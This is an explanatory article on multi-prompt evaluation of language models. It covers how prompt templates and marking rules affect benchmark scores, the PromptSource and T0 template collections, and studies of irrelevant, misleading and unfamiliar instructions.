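# Multi-prompt evaluation of language models: several prompt templates per task, and what they cost to write and run

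## What a prompt template is and how it enters a benchmark score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of test questions with known correct answers, and a model's score is normally the percentage it gets right. The questions are stored in a data file, and somebody has to turn each one into a prompt by adding an instruction, labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:", and perhaps a list of permitted answers. A prompt template is the text of such a prompt, with slots for the parts that change from question to question. Two templates that ask for the same thing can produce different scores for the same model and different rankings of a group of models.

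Multi-prompt evaluation means running a model on the same task under several templates (the template set) and reporting a summary of the scores instead of a single number. The practice goes back at least to 2021.

### From data field to mark

Natural language inference, for example, is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each row in a dataset for this task has a premise, a hypothesis and a label. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if the premise doesn't settle it. One row might have the premise "Two children are kicking a ball in the park", the hypothesis "Two children are outdoors" and the label "entailment". Sanh and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, give a template for such rows: "If {Premise} is true, is it also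 true that {Hypothesis}?" The permitted answers are yes, maybe and no, one for each label. Software copies the row's two sentences into the slots, and the resulting text is the prompt.

The model then produces an output, and a marking rule compares it with the expected answer. If the output is "Yes", the rule records a 1. A person would also mark "It must be, since parks are outdoors" correct, but a rule that looks for the word "yes" would record a 0. So a change of template can lower a score either by leading the model to a wrong answer or by changing only the form of a right one.

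Bach, Sanh and colleagues (2022), in *PromptSource*, describe writing a template as closer to programming than to labelling data, because a template is a function: it has to work on every row of the dataset, including rows its author never looked at. (They call the function itself a prompt. Usage in this literature is loose, but the difference matters for cost, since one template generates as many prompts as there are rows.)

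Our example prompt is zero-shot, meaning it contains an instruction but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, used these terms for a model whose weights stay fixed, so it learns from the examples only by reading them in the prompt. Their prompts typically had room for 10 to 100 examples. The template normally formats the solved examples too, so a small change to it recurs many times in one prompt.

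How a model responds to an instruction also depends on its training. Instruction tuning is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, applied it to a model with 137 billion parameters, using more than 60 datasets and ten hand-written templates for each. Such a model has already been trained on many phrasings of many tasks, so its scores might depend less on the wording of a new prompt. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced the standard deviation of the scores across templates on every group of tasks they tested.

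### Three ways of marking

The "yes" problem above is general. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that one answer can take many forms, and that the best automatic tools for recognising two forms as equivalent are the models being evaluated. Evaluators have three main ways around this, and the template's wording can interfere with each.

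In likelihood scoring, the evaluator lists the permitted answers, computes the probability the model assigns to each as a continuation of the prompt, and takes the most probable one as the model's answer, so no output has to be read. Long answers get low probabilities just because they are long, so Brown and colleagues mostly compared likelihoods per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). On three datasets they instead divided the probability of an answer after the full prompt by its probability after a bare "Answer:", to correct for how common the answer is in general. Sanh and colleagues made no correction for length. Probability is also divided among synonyms. Wei and colleagues note that if a prompt allows many ways of saying yes, the word "yes" may receive little probability and score below "no", so they appended the list of permitted answers to the prompt. Templates with and without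 such a list can therefore produce different scores even when the model leans toward the same answer under both.

The way a question was presented could greatly change an older model's score. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang et al., 2022), the paper behind the HELM benchmark, tested the 175-billion-parameter model OPT on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the right ending for a passage. OPT scored 79.1% when each ending went into a separate prompt and the evaluators compared the endings' probabilities. It scored 30.2%, close to guessing, when one prompt listed all the endings as in a multiple-choice exam.

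Answer extraction lets the model write freely and then looks for the answer with fixed rules, such as an exact match or a search pattern. It is the usual fallback for models available to outsiders only through a company's interface because, as Biderman and colleagues observe, many of those interfaces do not reveal the probabilities that likelihood scoring needs. The rules have to anticipate the forms an answer may take. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses six search patterns for its multiple-choice questions alone. If none of them matches, a language model judges whether the response indicates the correct letter. If the response still can't be interpreted, the benchmark excludes it from the calculation instead of counting it as wrong. This avoids penalizing models for unclear answers, but in a multi-prompt evaluation, a template that produced many unreadable answers would have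 its average calculated from fewer questions than the other templates.

A judge model is a language model that decides whether another model's answer means the same as the correct one. For short written answers, *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* takes the majority verdict of three judges from three companies, which are told to forgive only differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing. Judges handle answers like "It must be, since parks are outdoors" far better than a search pattern does. But a judge's instructions also come from a template, whose wording someone has to choose. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how judges react to rewording, has five equivalent templates for asking which of two responses is better. Researchers disagree about how much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the models and how much from the marking. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues,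 2025) attributes much of it to the marking.

### What can change from one prompt to another

Four things can change in a prompt while the task stays nominally the same.

The wording of the instruction is the obvious one. "Is it also true that" could become "does it follow that".

Formatting covers the details that a person reading aloud would hardly notice, such as a colon or a line break, capital letters, and whether options are marked (A) or 1. The number of combinations grows quickly. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, combined four sets of option labels, four delimiters between label and option, and three separators between options, which gave 48 formats with the same instruction.

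The question itself can also change. "Two children are kicking a ball in the park" might become "A couple of kids are playing football in the park". This is riskier than rewording an instruction, because someone must check that each question's original answer is still correct. In this example it may not be, since children kicking a ball aren't necessarily playing football. Liang and colleagues made cruder changes to their test questions, such as adding typing errors, and scored each model by its worst result across several altered versions. With this scoring, one of the most accurate models of 2022 fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on questions about stories.

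The final choice is which solved examples to include, how many, and in what order. Liang and colleagues repeated their evaluations with three random selections of examples. For 24 of 28 models, the median gap between the best and worst selection was under 3 points, but on one question-answering dataset it was about 17 points. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reviews earlier work in which reordering the examples caused large swings, and in which the best order for one model often did not work well for another. It also cites a later finding that models able to read hundreds of examples at once are much less sensitive to their order.

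Multi-prompt evaluation mainly varies the wording and formatting of the instruction, while the questions and any solved examples stay fixed. Some published template sets vary more than that. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses five variants for reasoning questions: a plain instruction, an instruction moved ahead of the question, a version with three solved examples, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and no instruction. A user might plausibly type any of these. But a model that does better with step-by-step reasoning has had more room to work out the answer, so "sensitivity to wording" is a poor description of the resulting gap.

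### The table of marks

Several templates and many questions produce a table. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, supply the notation. Let there be $I$ templates, one per row, and $J$ test examples, one per column. The entry $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if the model answers example $j$ correctly under template $i$, and 0 if it does not. The score under template $i$ is the average of its row:

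$$S_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} Y_{ij}$$

An ordinary benchmark result is a single $S_i$, while a multi-prompt result summarizes all of them, usually with simple statistics. The mean is the average of the $S_i$, and the median is the middle value after sorting. The maximum and minimum are the best and worst scores, and the spread is the difference between them. The interquartile range is the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles, so a single outlying template affects it much less than it affects the spread.

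Here are two invented models under three templates, with scores in percent:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 80 | 62 |
| Template 2 | 60 | 61 |
| Template 3 | 40 | 60 |
| Mean | 60 | 61 |
| Median | 60 | 61 |
| Maximum | 80 | 62 |
| Minimum | 40 | 60 |
| Spread | 40 | 2 |
| Interquartile range | 20 | 1 |

(With only three scores the percentiles fall between data points. The table uses linear interpolation, and other conventions give other values.)

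A would beat B by 18 points on a benchmark that used only template 1 and lose by 20 on one that used only template 3, and neither result would be an error. Someone who can search for a good template and then keep it should prefer A, which has the higher maximum. Someone who has no control over how users phrase things should probably prefer B, whose mean is slightly higher and whose worst case is far better. Polo and colleagues similarly treat the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert at writing prompts could reach, and the 5th as what a user without that skill would get. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) turns the maximum and the average into formal metrics for different kinds of user, and uses a statistic called Kendall's W to measure how far templates agree on the order of models.

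All of these summaries depend on the template set. Without template 3, A's mean rises to 70 and B's becomes 61.5, which reverses their ranking.

Row averages also don't show which questions the model got right. On a test of 100 questions, a model could score 60 with each of two templates and still get as many as 80 questions right with one template but wrong with the other. Adding templates also doesn't make up for having too few questions. Biderman and colleagues distinguish variation across prompts from the uncertainty due to the choice of test questions, which a standard error estimates. On 100 questions, the one-point lead of B's mean over A's is well within the uncertainty due to the choice of questions.

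### One template per task

Most well-known benchmarks came with one instruction template per task. Mizrahi and colleagues list MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM as examples. A smaller benchmark, LMENTRY, averaged scores over three templates. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) opened every prompt with "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about [subject]." Up to five solved examples followed, the same ones for every question in a subject, then the question, then "Answer:". The model's choice was whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability.

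The convention of giving every model the same prompt is cheap and treats the models identically, but it can still favour some over others. Liang and colleagues standardised prompts across 30 models so that all were tested in the same way, and found that different models did best with different formats. On the science questions of OpenBookQA, OPT scored 58.6% under one way of presenting the options and 30.9% under another, while an early Anthropic model scored 55.8% and 69.6%. Those models date from 2022, so the results don't show how large the gap would be for current ones.

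The convention also doesn't guarantee that everyone uses the same template. Biderman and colleagues describe a comparison of three implementations of MMLU that produced widely different scores and changed the order of the models. Their software, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, now supports running several templates per task but still ships with a default. When they choose that default, they give first priority to whatever the people who train models agree on. In August 2026, *Check The Scoreboard*, a study of scoring schemes for multiple-choice tests, used the standard prompts from Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, and listed among its limitations that other prompts could change the rankings.

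### What a second template costs

Multi-prompt evaluation first requires people to write and check the templates. A template's author has to study the dataset, draft a wording, look at the prompts it generates for many rows, and record which answers are valid. In Bach and colleagues' workflow, other contributors then review the result. This work grows with the number of tasks and templates, but a finished template can be reused for every later model.

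The templates also have to be run again for each new model. Running every template on every question takes $I \times J$ evaluations. MMLU has 14,079 test questions, so 100 templates require about 1.4 million prompts per model, and a panel of three judges would add three calls for every answer. The original HELM evaluation used one template per task and took 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees to commercial providers and about 19,500 hours of GPU time. Ten templates per task would have multiplied those figures by roughly ten.

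## Templates written by volunteers: PromptSource and T0, 2021–2022

Someone also has to write the extra templates. The largest early collection came from volunteers in BigScience, a year-long open project that Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face started so that researchers could study large language models outside the big technology companies. One of its working groups wanted to train a model on many tasks, each phrased in many ways, and needed thousands of templates. The group built a writing tool called PromptSource, gathered the results in the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), and trained a model called T0 on part of the pool. Because it already had so many templates, the group could also test T0 with several per dataset, and *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports how the scores varied.

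### A template as a small program

Because a template, like a function in a program, runs on every row of a dataset, one mistake in it can spoil thousands of prompts. *PromptSource* divides the work into five steps:

1. **Explore.** The author reads the dataset's description and browses its rows.
2. **Write.** The author drafts a wording in an editor. Each time the author saves, the editor displays the prompt that the draft produces for the current row.
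3. **Document.** The author records where the wording came from, which answers are valid, whether the template lists them, which metrics suit it, and whether it keeps to the task the dataset was made for.
4. **Vary.** The author repeats the writing and documenting to produce several templates for the same dataset.
5. **Review.** Other contributors check the templates the way programmers check each other's code, with automatic tests and a look at the prompts that come out.

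The developers first tried letting people write templates in the programming language Python, but the results were hard to analyse. Fixed rules had the opposite problem, since no list of rules could cover so many kinds of task. They settled on Jinja, a language that web developers use for filling page layouts with data. The project's README file, in *PromptSource*, gives this template for SNLI, a natural language inference dataset:

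```
{{premise}}
Question: Does this imply that "{{hypothesis}}"? Yes, no, or maybe?
|||
{{answer_choices[label]}}
```

Double braces mark the slots, and the three vertical bars separate the prompt from the expected answer. In the dataset, the label is a number: 0 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 2 for contradiction. The author enters the answer choices in a separate field, here "Yes ||| Maybe ||| No", and the last line picks the one whose position matches the label. A row about children kicking a ball in the park, with label 0, gets the expected answer "Yes". Under likelihood scoring, the software compares the probabilities of these three words.

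The order of that list is easy to get wrong. Sanh and colleagues print the same template for two other inference datasets, ANLI and CB, but the choices are "yes, maybe, no" for ANLI and "yes, no, maybe" for CB, because CB numbers its labels differently. An author who copied the ANLI list into the CB template would get fluent prompts but the wrong answer key for every row that isn't an entailment.

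Templates can also contain conditions. COPA is a dataset that gives an event and asks for its more likely cause or effect. Two of its 12 templates work only for effects and two only for causes, since a template that asks "Why?" doesn't fit a question about what happened next. For the other rows, these templates produce an empty prompt, which the software skips. This is harmless in training, but in an evaluation each of the four templates is scored on only some of the questions. Part of any difference between their scores and those of the other templates may therefore come from the questions rather than the wording.

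### Guidelines and review in place of agreement scores

To check the templates, Bach and colleagues relied on written guidelines and on a review of each template before it entered the collection. The usual check for labels, which is to have two people label the same examples and measure how often they agree, doesn't work for templates. Templates are meant to vary, so two good authors should write different ones for the same dataset, and low agreement wouldn't mean that either had made a mistake.

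The main rule was that a template must state the task in natural language that a non-specialist adult can understand, so pure code was not allowed. The expected output had to contain only the answer, so an opening such as "The answer is" belonged in the prompt. Sanh and colleagues add that the organisers removed templates that required counting or numbered positions. In a reading test, for example, the model should copy the words of the answer instead of giving their position in the passage.

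The guidelines also called for 5 to 10 or more templates per dataset, with some listing the valid answers. The request for lists came from early experiments in which templates without them tended to score worse, whereas most of the guidelines concern whether a person could follow the prompt.

The organisers also encouraged contributors to be inventive. In one template for Quora Question Pairs, a dataset of question pairs that may be duplicates, the user poses as a Quora administrator who can merge duplicate posts and ends by asking, "Can I merge these two questions?" Contributors could reverse a task, for instance by asking for a plausible question to go with a given answer. The group used these reversed templates for training but left them out of the reported evaluations, because the datasets' published metrics and baselines don't apply to them.

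A reviewer can catch a missing slot, a confusing sentence or a wrong answer list by reading a template, but will find it much harder to judge how a model will respond to it.

### What the volunteers put in

Sanh and colleagues count 36 contributors from 24 institutions in 8 countries, who wrote 2,073 templates for 177 datasets, an average of 11.7 per dataset and about 58 per contributor. Bach and colleagues, counting in January 2022, report slightly fewer templates (2,052, for 170 datasets) but more people (almost 50, in 10 countries), and neither paper explains the difference.

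The average of 11.7 templates per dataset overstates how many an evaluator can use. Many datasets have several subsets, each with its own templates. Bach and colleagues report an average of 7.6 templates per subset, of which 5.6 keep to the original task, so an evaluator can expect five or six usable templates for a given task.

Neither paper reports how many hours the volunteers spent, and neither does BigScience's web page for *PromptSource*, which calls the collection "a massive effort". Sanh and colleagues do report computing time, which was 27 hours on a large Google TPU system for one training run of T0 and about 270 hours for all their training. The closest measure of human effort is the T0 paper's authorship rule, which required each author to contribute templates that passed review for at least three datasets. At 5 to 10 templates per dataset, the minimum was 15 to 30 templates.

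The volunteers collected some templates from earlier papers instead of writing new ones. Seven of the ten templates for RTE, a small inference dataset with two labels, are credited to an earlier paper.

The papers also give no count of templates that reviewers rejected, and no error rate for those they accepted. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigscience-workshop/promptsource issues and pull requests* lists later complaints from users, titled "trec templates are broken" and "Possibly incorrect prompt", along with a fix to a template for RACE, a reading test. An earlier fix concerned the field names of TREC, a dataset of question types, so the TREC templates may have broken because somebody renamed a column in the data. TREC and RACE were used to train models in the T0 family, not to evaluate them, so these faults probably didn't directly distort the reported test scores.

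Maintenance seems to have stopped. The repository record for *PromptSource* shows 695 changes by 65 people, and none in the last year it covers.

### Scoring T0 with every template

T0 has 11 billion parameters and is a version of Google's T5 that the group trained further on P3 templates. For testing, Sanh and colleagues held back every dataset belonging to four kinds of task. This left 11 test datasets:

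- natural language inference: RTE, CB and the three rounds of ANLI
- working out what a pronoun or a blank refers to: WSC and Winogrande
- choosing how a text continues, or the cause or effect of an event: COPA, StoryCloze and HellaSwag
- deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences: WiC

For each dataset they ran all the templates that kept to the original task, and reported the median accuracy and the interquartile range. (A second group of 14 tests, from BIG-bench, had only the one template that its maintainers supplied.)

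The T0 team didn't pick the best template for each dataset, because doing so requires comparing scores on questions with known answers. Following earlier work by Ethan Perez and colleagues, they argue that a score obtained this way is no longer truly zero-shot, since labelled examples helped choose the template. The problem would have been especially direct here, because the T0 scores mostly come from the datasets' validation questions, which people usually use to tune their prompts.

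T0's median score matched or beat GPT-3's score on 9 of the 11 datasets, although GPT-3 is about 16 times as large. GPT-3's developers had published a score for only one template per dataset, and Sanh and colleagues suspected that they had picked the best template by tuning on validation questions. If so, the comparison favored GPT-3, because it set GPT-3's best score against T0's typical one.

The median can hide templates that fail badly. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of whether a model can recognise stereotypes, T0's median was 83.8% but its mean was only 59.2%. For the mean to be that far below the median, some templates must have scored under 35%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two sentences. The interquartile range might have revealed the problem, but the paper gives only the mean and median for this test.

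### Training on more templates

The group also wanted to know whether a model that has practised on more phrasings depends less on the phrasing of a new task. They compared four models with the same design, which differed in the average number of templates per training dataset:

- 0: the starting model, with no training on templates
- 1: one template per dataset, chosen at random
- 5.7: all the templates that keep to the original task
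- 8.03: all templates, including the reversed ones (this is T0 itself)

The three trained models had the same settings and number of training steps. The table gives their median percent accuracy across the test templates.

| Test dataset | 0 | 1 | 5.7 | 8.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 51.81 | 79.24 | 74.91 | 81.23 |
| CB | 33.93 | 50.89 | 64.29 | 78.57 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 32.85 | 40.05 | 43.20 | 44.70 |
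| ANLI, round 2 | 32.90 | 38.20 | 38.60 | 39.40 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33.75 | 39.33 | 38.58 | 42.42 |
| WSC | 57.69 | 56.25 | 63.46 | 64.42 |
| Winogrande | 50.71 | 57.22 | 58.80 | 60.46 |
| COPA | 55.00 | 87.50 | 91.69 | 90.79 |
| StoryCloze | 48.85 | 93.00 | 95.88 | 94.71 |
| HellaSwag | 27.73 | 33.27 | 35.20 | 33.65 |
| WiC | 50.24 | 54.94 | 54.94 | 57.21 |

Most of the gain came from the first template. It raised the median on 10 of the 11 datasets, by more than 40 points on StoryCloze, but didn't consistently narrow the interquartile range. Going from 1 template to an average of 5.7 raised the median on 8 datasets and narrowed the range on 7. Adding the reversed templates narrowed the range on 8. Sanh and colleagues write that adding them also raised the median on 9 datasets, but their table shows 8.

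There is modest evidence that more phrasings make a model steadier. The budget of 270 hours allows for about ten full training runs, including preliminary ones, so each column probably comes from a single run, and a repeat might change some of the smaller differences. The reversed templates in the last step also add new tasks as well as new wordings, and either could have helped.

Wei and colleagues, who trained a similar but much larger model at about the same time, found that extra templates made almost no difference. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the results differed because their own templates were more varied in length and style, like the one about the Quora administrator, but they didn't test this.

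In a further experiment they increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55, using all the available templates each time. The interquartile range narrowed on only one of the five remaining test datasets at the first step and on two at the second. On ANLI some templates always did badly, so the gap between good and bad templates grew when the others improved. They write that the median rose on all five datasets at each step, but their table shows it falling on three at the first, including a drop from 81.23% to 64.98% on RTE.

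### GPT-3 on ten RTE templates

GPT-3's developers published one score per dataset, so their paper didn't show how much the model's performance depended on the wording of the prompt. In a small check, Sanh and colleagues sent the RTE questions to GPT-3 through OpenAI's commercial API, using the same ten templates as for T0, including the one from the GPT-3 paper.

With that template GPT-3 scored 58.8%, below the published 63.5%. Its median on the other nine was 52.96%, with an interquartile range of 1.28 points. RTE has two possible answers, so a score near 53% is little better than guessing. T0's median on the same ten templates was 81.23%.

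The template was identical, so it can't explain the 4.7-point gap between 58.8% and 63.5%. The check may not have used the same model, because OpenAI didn't disclose which of its commercial models corresponded to those in the paper. Some other detail of the set-up could also have differed.

The T0 paper concludes that T0 "could be more robust to prompt formulation" than GPT-3. GPT-3 failed with all nine templates, so its small interquartile range of 1.28 points doesn't show that it was the more robust model. Measures of variation are hard to interpret without the level of the scores.

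The templates also differ in their answer words. The one from the GPT-3 paper asks "True or False?", while the other nine ask for yes or no. Under likelihood scoring, a model that tends to favour "yes" or "no" will do badly on every yes-or-no template, however the rest of the sentence is worded. The nine low scores may therefore reflect the shared answer words more than nine separate failures to understand a wording, and the check can't separate the two explanations. Hua and colleagues later attributed much of the reported sensitivity to marking methods, which makes the answer words a plausible cause. The GPT-3 model tested also dates from 2020 and had no instruction tuning, so its scores are poor evidence about current models.

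### A fault in the whole template set

HellaSwag offers four possible endings for each passage, so guessing scores about 25%. T0's median score was 33.65% and its mean was 33.58%, which suggests it had learned almost nothing about the task.

Every template for HellaSwag's original task contained an instruction or question, such as "Complete the description with an appropriate ending", and a list of the four endings. Wei and colleagues had conjectured that instructions are largely redundant for tasks that amount to finishing a sentence. Sanh and colleagues therefore retested T0 with no instruction, and its score rose to 57.93%, about the same as the score of Wei and colleagues' model.

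That is a gain of 24 points, while the medians of the four models in the training comparison differ by less than 8 points on this dataset. Someone with only the original results would have no reason to suspect the templates, since the mean and the median agreed and every template had passed review. A dozen more templates in the same style would probably have produced similarly low scores. Multi-prompt evaluation measures variation within the template set, so it can't detect a problem that all the templates share.

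The exact problem with the HellaSwag templates is less clear. A prompt that only gives the model a text to continue doesn't need a list of endings, so the second test may have removed the list along with the instruction. Liang and colleagues' result for OPT suggests that the list was the problem, since OPT did far worse on HellaSwag when a single prompt listed all the endings. The templates were still intelligible. T0+, a variant trained on HellaSwag with these templates, reached a median of 85.79% with them, though scores on templates a model has trained on need separate treatment.

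Leaving out the instruction did little for Winogrande, where the model chooses which of two names fills a blank in a sentence. The conjecture about instructions should have applied there too, but T0 scored 62.15% without an instruction, against a median of 60.46% with one. Removing instructions therefore isn't a general fix, and evaluators would have to test each dataset for such faults.

Sanh and colleagues also tested T0 on a twelfth dataset, LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. T0 scored 18.7% on the standard version, 27.8% when they presented it as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, as GPT-3's developers had done, and 40.5% when they also switched to the version of the text that GPT-3's developers had used. Partly because of these discrepancies, they left LAMBADA out of the main results. The decision seems reasonable, but it means the reported datasets exclude one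 on which presentation had a very large effect.

### Five templates at random

Later BigScience projects reused both PromptSource and the way of working. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the project's 176-billion-parameter multilingual model, describes an evaluation with templates that volunteers wrote in PromptSource and several reviewers checked. The evaluators connected PromptSource to the Language Model Evaluation Harness so that the harness could run the templates automatically. For each of seven English SuperGLUE tasks, they drew five templates at random and used the same five for every model.

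They also kept the rule against tuning templates by trying them on a model, because they wanted to estimate the results a new user would get. They argue that a best-case score reached through trial and error is harder to reproduce and less representative.

On CB and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, BLOOM and several other models did clearly better than chance. On most of the other tasks, the best templates looked better than chance but the average across templates did not. *BLOOM* attributed the success of individual templates on those tasks mainly to statistical variation. If a model is guessing, one of five templates will score highest by luck, and reporting only that one would make the model seem able to do the task. Adding a single solved example to the prompt reduced the variation across templates but raised scores only slightly, and not in every case.

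The templates differed more clearly on translation. The evaluators compared four, from a bare pattern of language name, sentence, equals sign and second language name to longer ones such as "if the original version says [sentence]; then the L2 version should say:" (L2 stands for the target language). The longer templates tended to do best, and the bare pattern did very poorly when the prompt had no solved example. Two general problems were that BLOOM kept writing after the translation or answered in the wrong language. On a set of informal dialogues, the evaluators cut off the extra text that BLOOM wrote after its translations when given the bare pattern. This raised the English-to-French score from 5.7 to 37.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

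*Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) describes a similar procedure for BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM. BigScience extended P3 to 46 languages for training. For testing, the evaluators again drew five PromptSource templates at random per dataset, used them for every language and reported the median. These projects ran a fixed sample of five templates, whereas T0's evaluators had run every suitable template in the pool. Using five limits the computation needed to evaluate each new model, but makes the median depend more on which templates are drawn.

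## Templates a model has been trained on, and templates that make no sense

The T0 team judged robustness by how little scores varied across templates that all asked for the same task. A model whose answers didn't depend on the instruction would also do well on this measure. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) therefore compares proper instructions with templates that ask for the wrong task or for no task.

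### Irrelevant and misleading templates

They wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference, in five categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | {premise} Are we justified in saying that "{hypothesis}"? |
| Moderately misleading (a related task) | {premise} Can that be paraphrased as: "{hypothesis}"? |
| Extremely misleading (an unrelated task) | {premise} is this a sports news? {hypothesis} |
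| Irrelevant | the premise, then "If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong", then the hypothesis |
| Null | {premise} {hypothesis} |

The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion, and included several sizes of T5 and T0. In most of the tests, Webson and Pavlick trained the model's weights on 4 to 256 labelled examples written in the template. For GPT-3, they put 16 solved examples in the prompt instead. The main test was RTE, with "yes" and "no" as the answers.

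With examples to learn from, every model did about as well with the irrelevant templates as with the instructive ones. The models usually did much worse with null templates.

The misleading templates had less consistent effects. Moderately misleading ones hurt ALBERT and the 3-billion-parameter T5, while extremely misleading ones hurt T0. Both kinds hurt the 11-billion-parameter T5. Webson and Pavlick write that each model did significantly worse with at least one kind, but their table shows no significant difference for GPT-3 or the smallest T5.

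Labelled examples reveal the task whatever the template, so tests without examples are more informative. Only the T0 models scored well above chance in these tests. T0++, a version trained on more datasets, did better on average with instructive templates than with any other category. But it scored 78% with the template "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with "Are we justified in saying". All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that was judging grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%.

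The answer words mattered more than the rest of the template. After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22 points lower when "no" meant entailment and "yes" meant no entailment. T0 learned faster from a template that asked whether the paragraph starts with "the" and used "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper instruction that used "cat" and "dog". The T0 team found that GPT-3 scored low on nine yes-or-no templates, and these results support the suspicion that the answer words those templates shared largely caused the low scores.

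### People with the same templates

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with an irrelevant instruction. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this on online workers in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, with 597 responses, and found that the assumption was wrong. When the text between the two sentences was a complaint about inflections in Middle English, people still gave the correct inference answer 79% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4 and 83% for T0++.

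People followed misleading instructions. When asked whether two sentences meant the same thing, they answered that question and so got the inference question wrong, because the examples were chosen so that the two tasks had opposite answers. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do inference regardless of the instructions. GPT-4 behaved more like people, though its results varied a lot between templates.

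A good score with a misleading template is still a sign that a model may not understand instructions, but a good score with an irrelevant template is little evidence either way. A model can score similarly across equivalent templates because it understands all of them or because it disregards all of them. To find out which, an evaluator can add a template for a different task and check whether the answers change.

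### Searching for irrelevant prompts in 2026

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) returned to the question with newer models and searched for irrelevant prompts that work well. A language model wrote 24 candidates based on features such as a persona, a tone or a ritual, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the task. The researchers kept the five that scored best on labelled questions, had the language model turn them into 24 new ones, and ran three such rounds.

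Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks with the winning irrelevant prompts, 60.1% with the best of seven standard prompting methods, and 68.0% with PromptWizard, a tool that tunes prompts to the task. On three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts roughly tied with the best alternative.

Here the irrelevant text came with a complete question, from which the model could work out the task, as people did in the earlier study. That explains why the prompts did no harm, but not why they beat sensible ones. Part of the reason may be the form of the answers. With the standard methods, Qwen3.5-27B scored only 47% to 83% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller and older model, scored 82.6% on a sample of the same problems in *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), where a judge model marked the answers. The marking may therefore have missed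 some of Qwen's right answers because of their form.

Two further results of Batorski and colleagues fit this explanation. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, gibberish with only a few meaningful words, all about the output format, did as well as readable irrelevant prompts. The prompts also transferred badly between tasks. OLMo-3-7B scored 90% on GSM8K with a prompt found for GSM8K and 14% with one found for medical multiple-choice questions, as one might expect if the medical prompt steered it toward answering with a letter. Because the search selected prompts by score, an irrelevant prompt chosen at random would probably do worse.

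### Familiar and new wordings

An instruction-tuned model may do well with a template simply because it trained on that template. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) measured this effect in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*. They asked 36 graduate students in natural language processing to write the instructions they would use, and collected 319. They used 160 of these in the evaluations, 20 for MMLU and 10 for each of 14 BIG-bench tasks, and compared them with instructions for the same types of task from the collections on which the models had trained.

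The table gives average accuracy in percent, with MMLU counting for a quarter and three groups of BIG-bench tasks for the rest.

| Model | Instructions from training | New instructions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 |

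The average drop in this table is 3.8 points. The paper's text gives larger drops, over five points on average and 6.9 points for the largest Flan-T5, and doesn't explain the difference.

Scores also varied more with new instructions. For the larger Flan-T5, the standard deviation across instructions rose from 2.1 to 5.2 points. An evaluator who had used only the familiar instructions would have overestimated how well and how consistently the model performed for a new user.

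Performance on MMLU dropped by less than one point for every model except the smaller Alpaca. Sun and colleagues suggest that this was because the students' instructions for multiple-choice questions resembled the familiar ones. They compared the model's internal representations of the prompts and found that the new MMLU instructions were closer to their nearest familiar neighbours than the new BIG-bench instructions were to theirs. Across individual instructions, though, this distance only weakly predicted the size of the drop.

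In a smaller test on seven BIG-bench datasets, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did better on average with familiar instructions for the *wrong* task than with new instructions for the right one. The wrong instructions called for the same form of output, such as a choice between categories. Perhaps the model took the form of the answer from the instructions and inferred the rest from the question.

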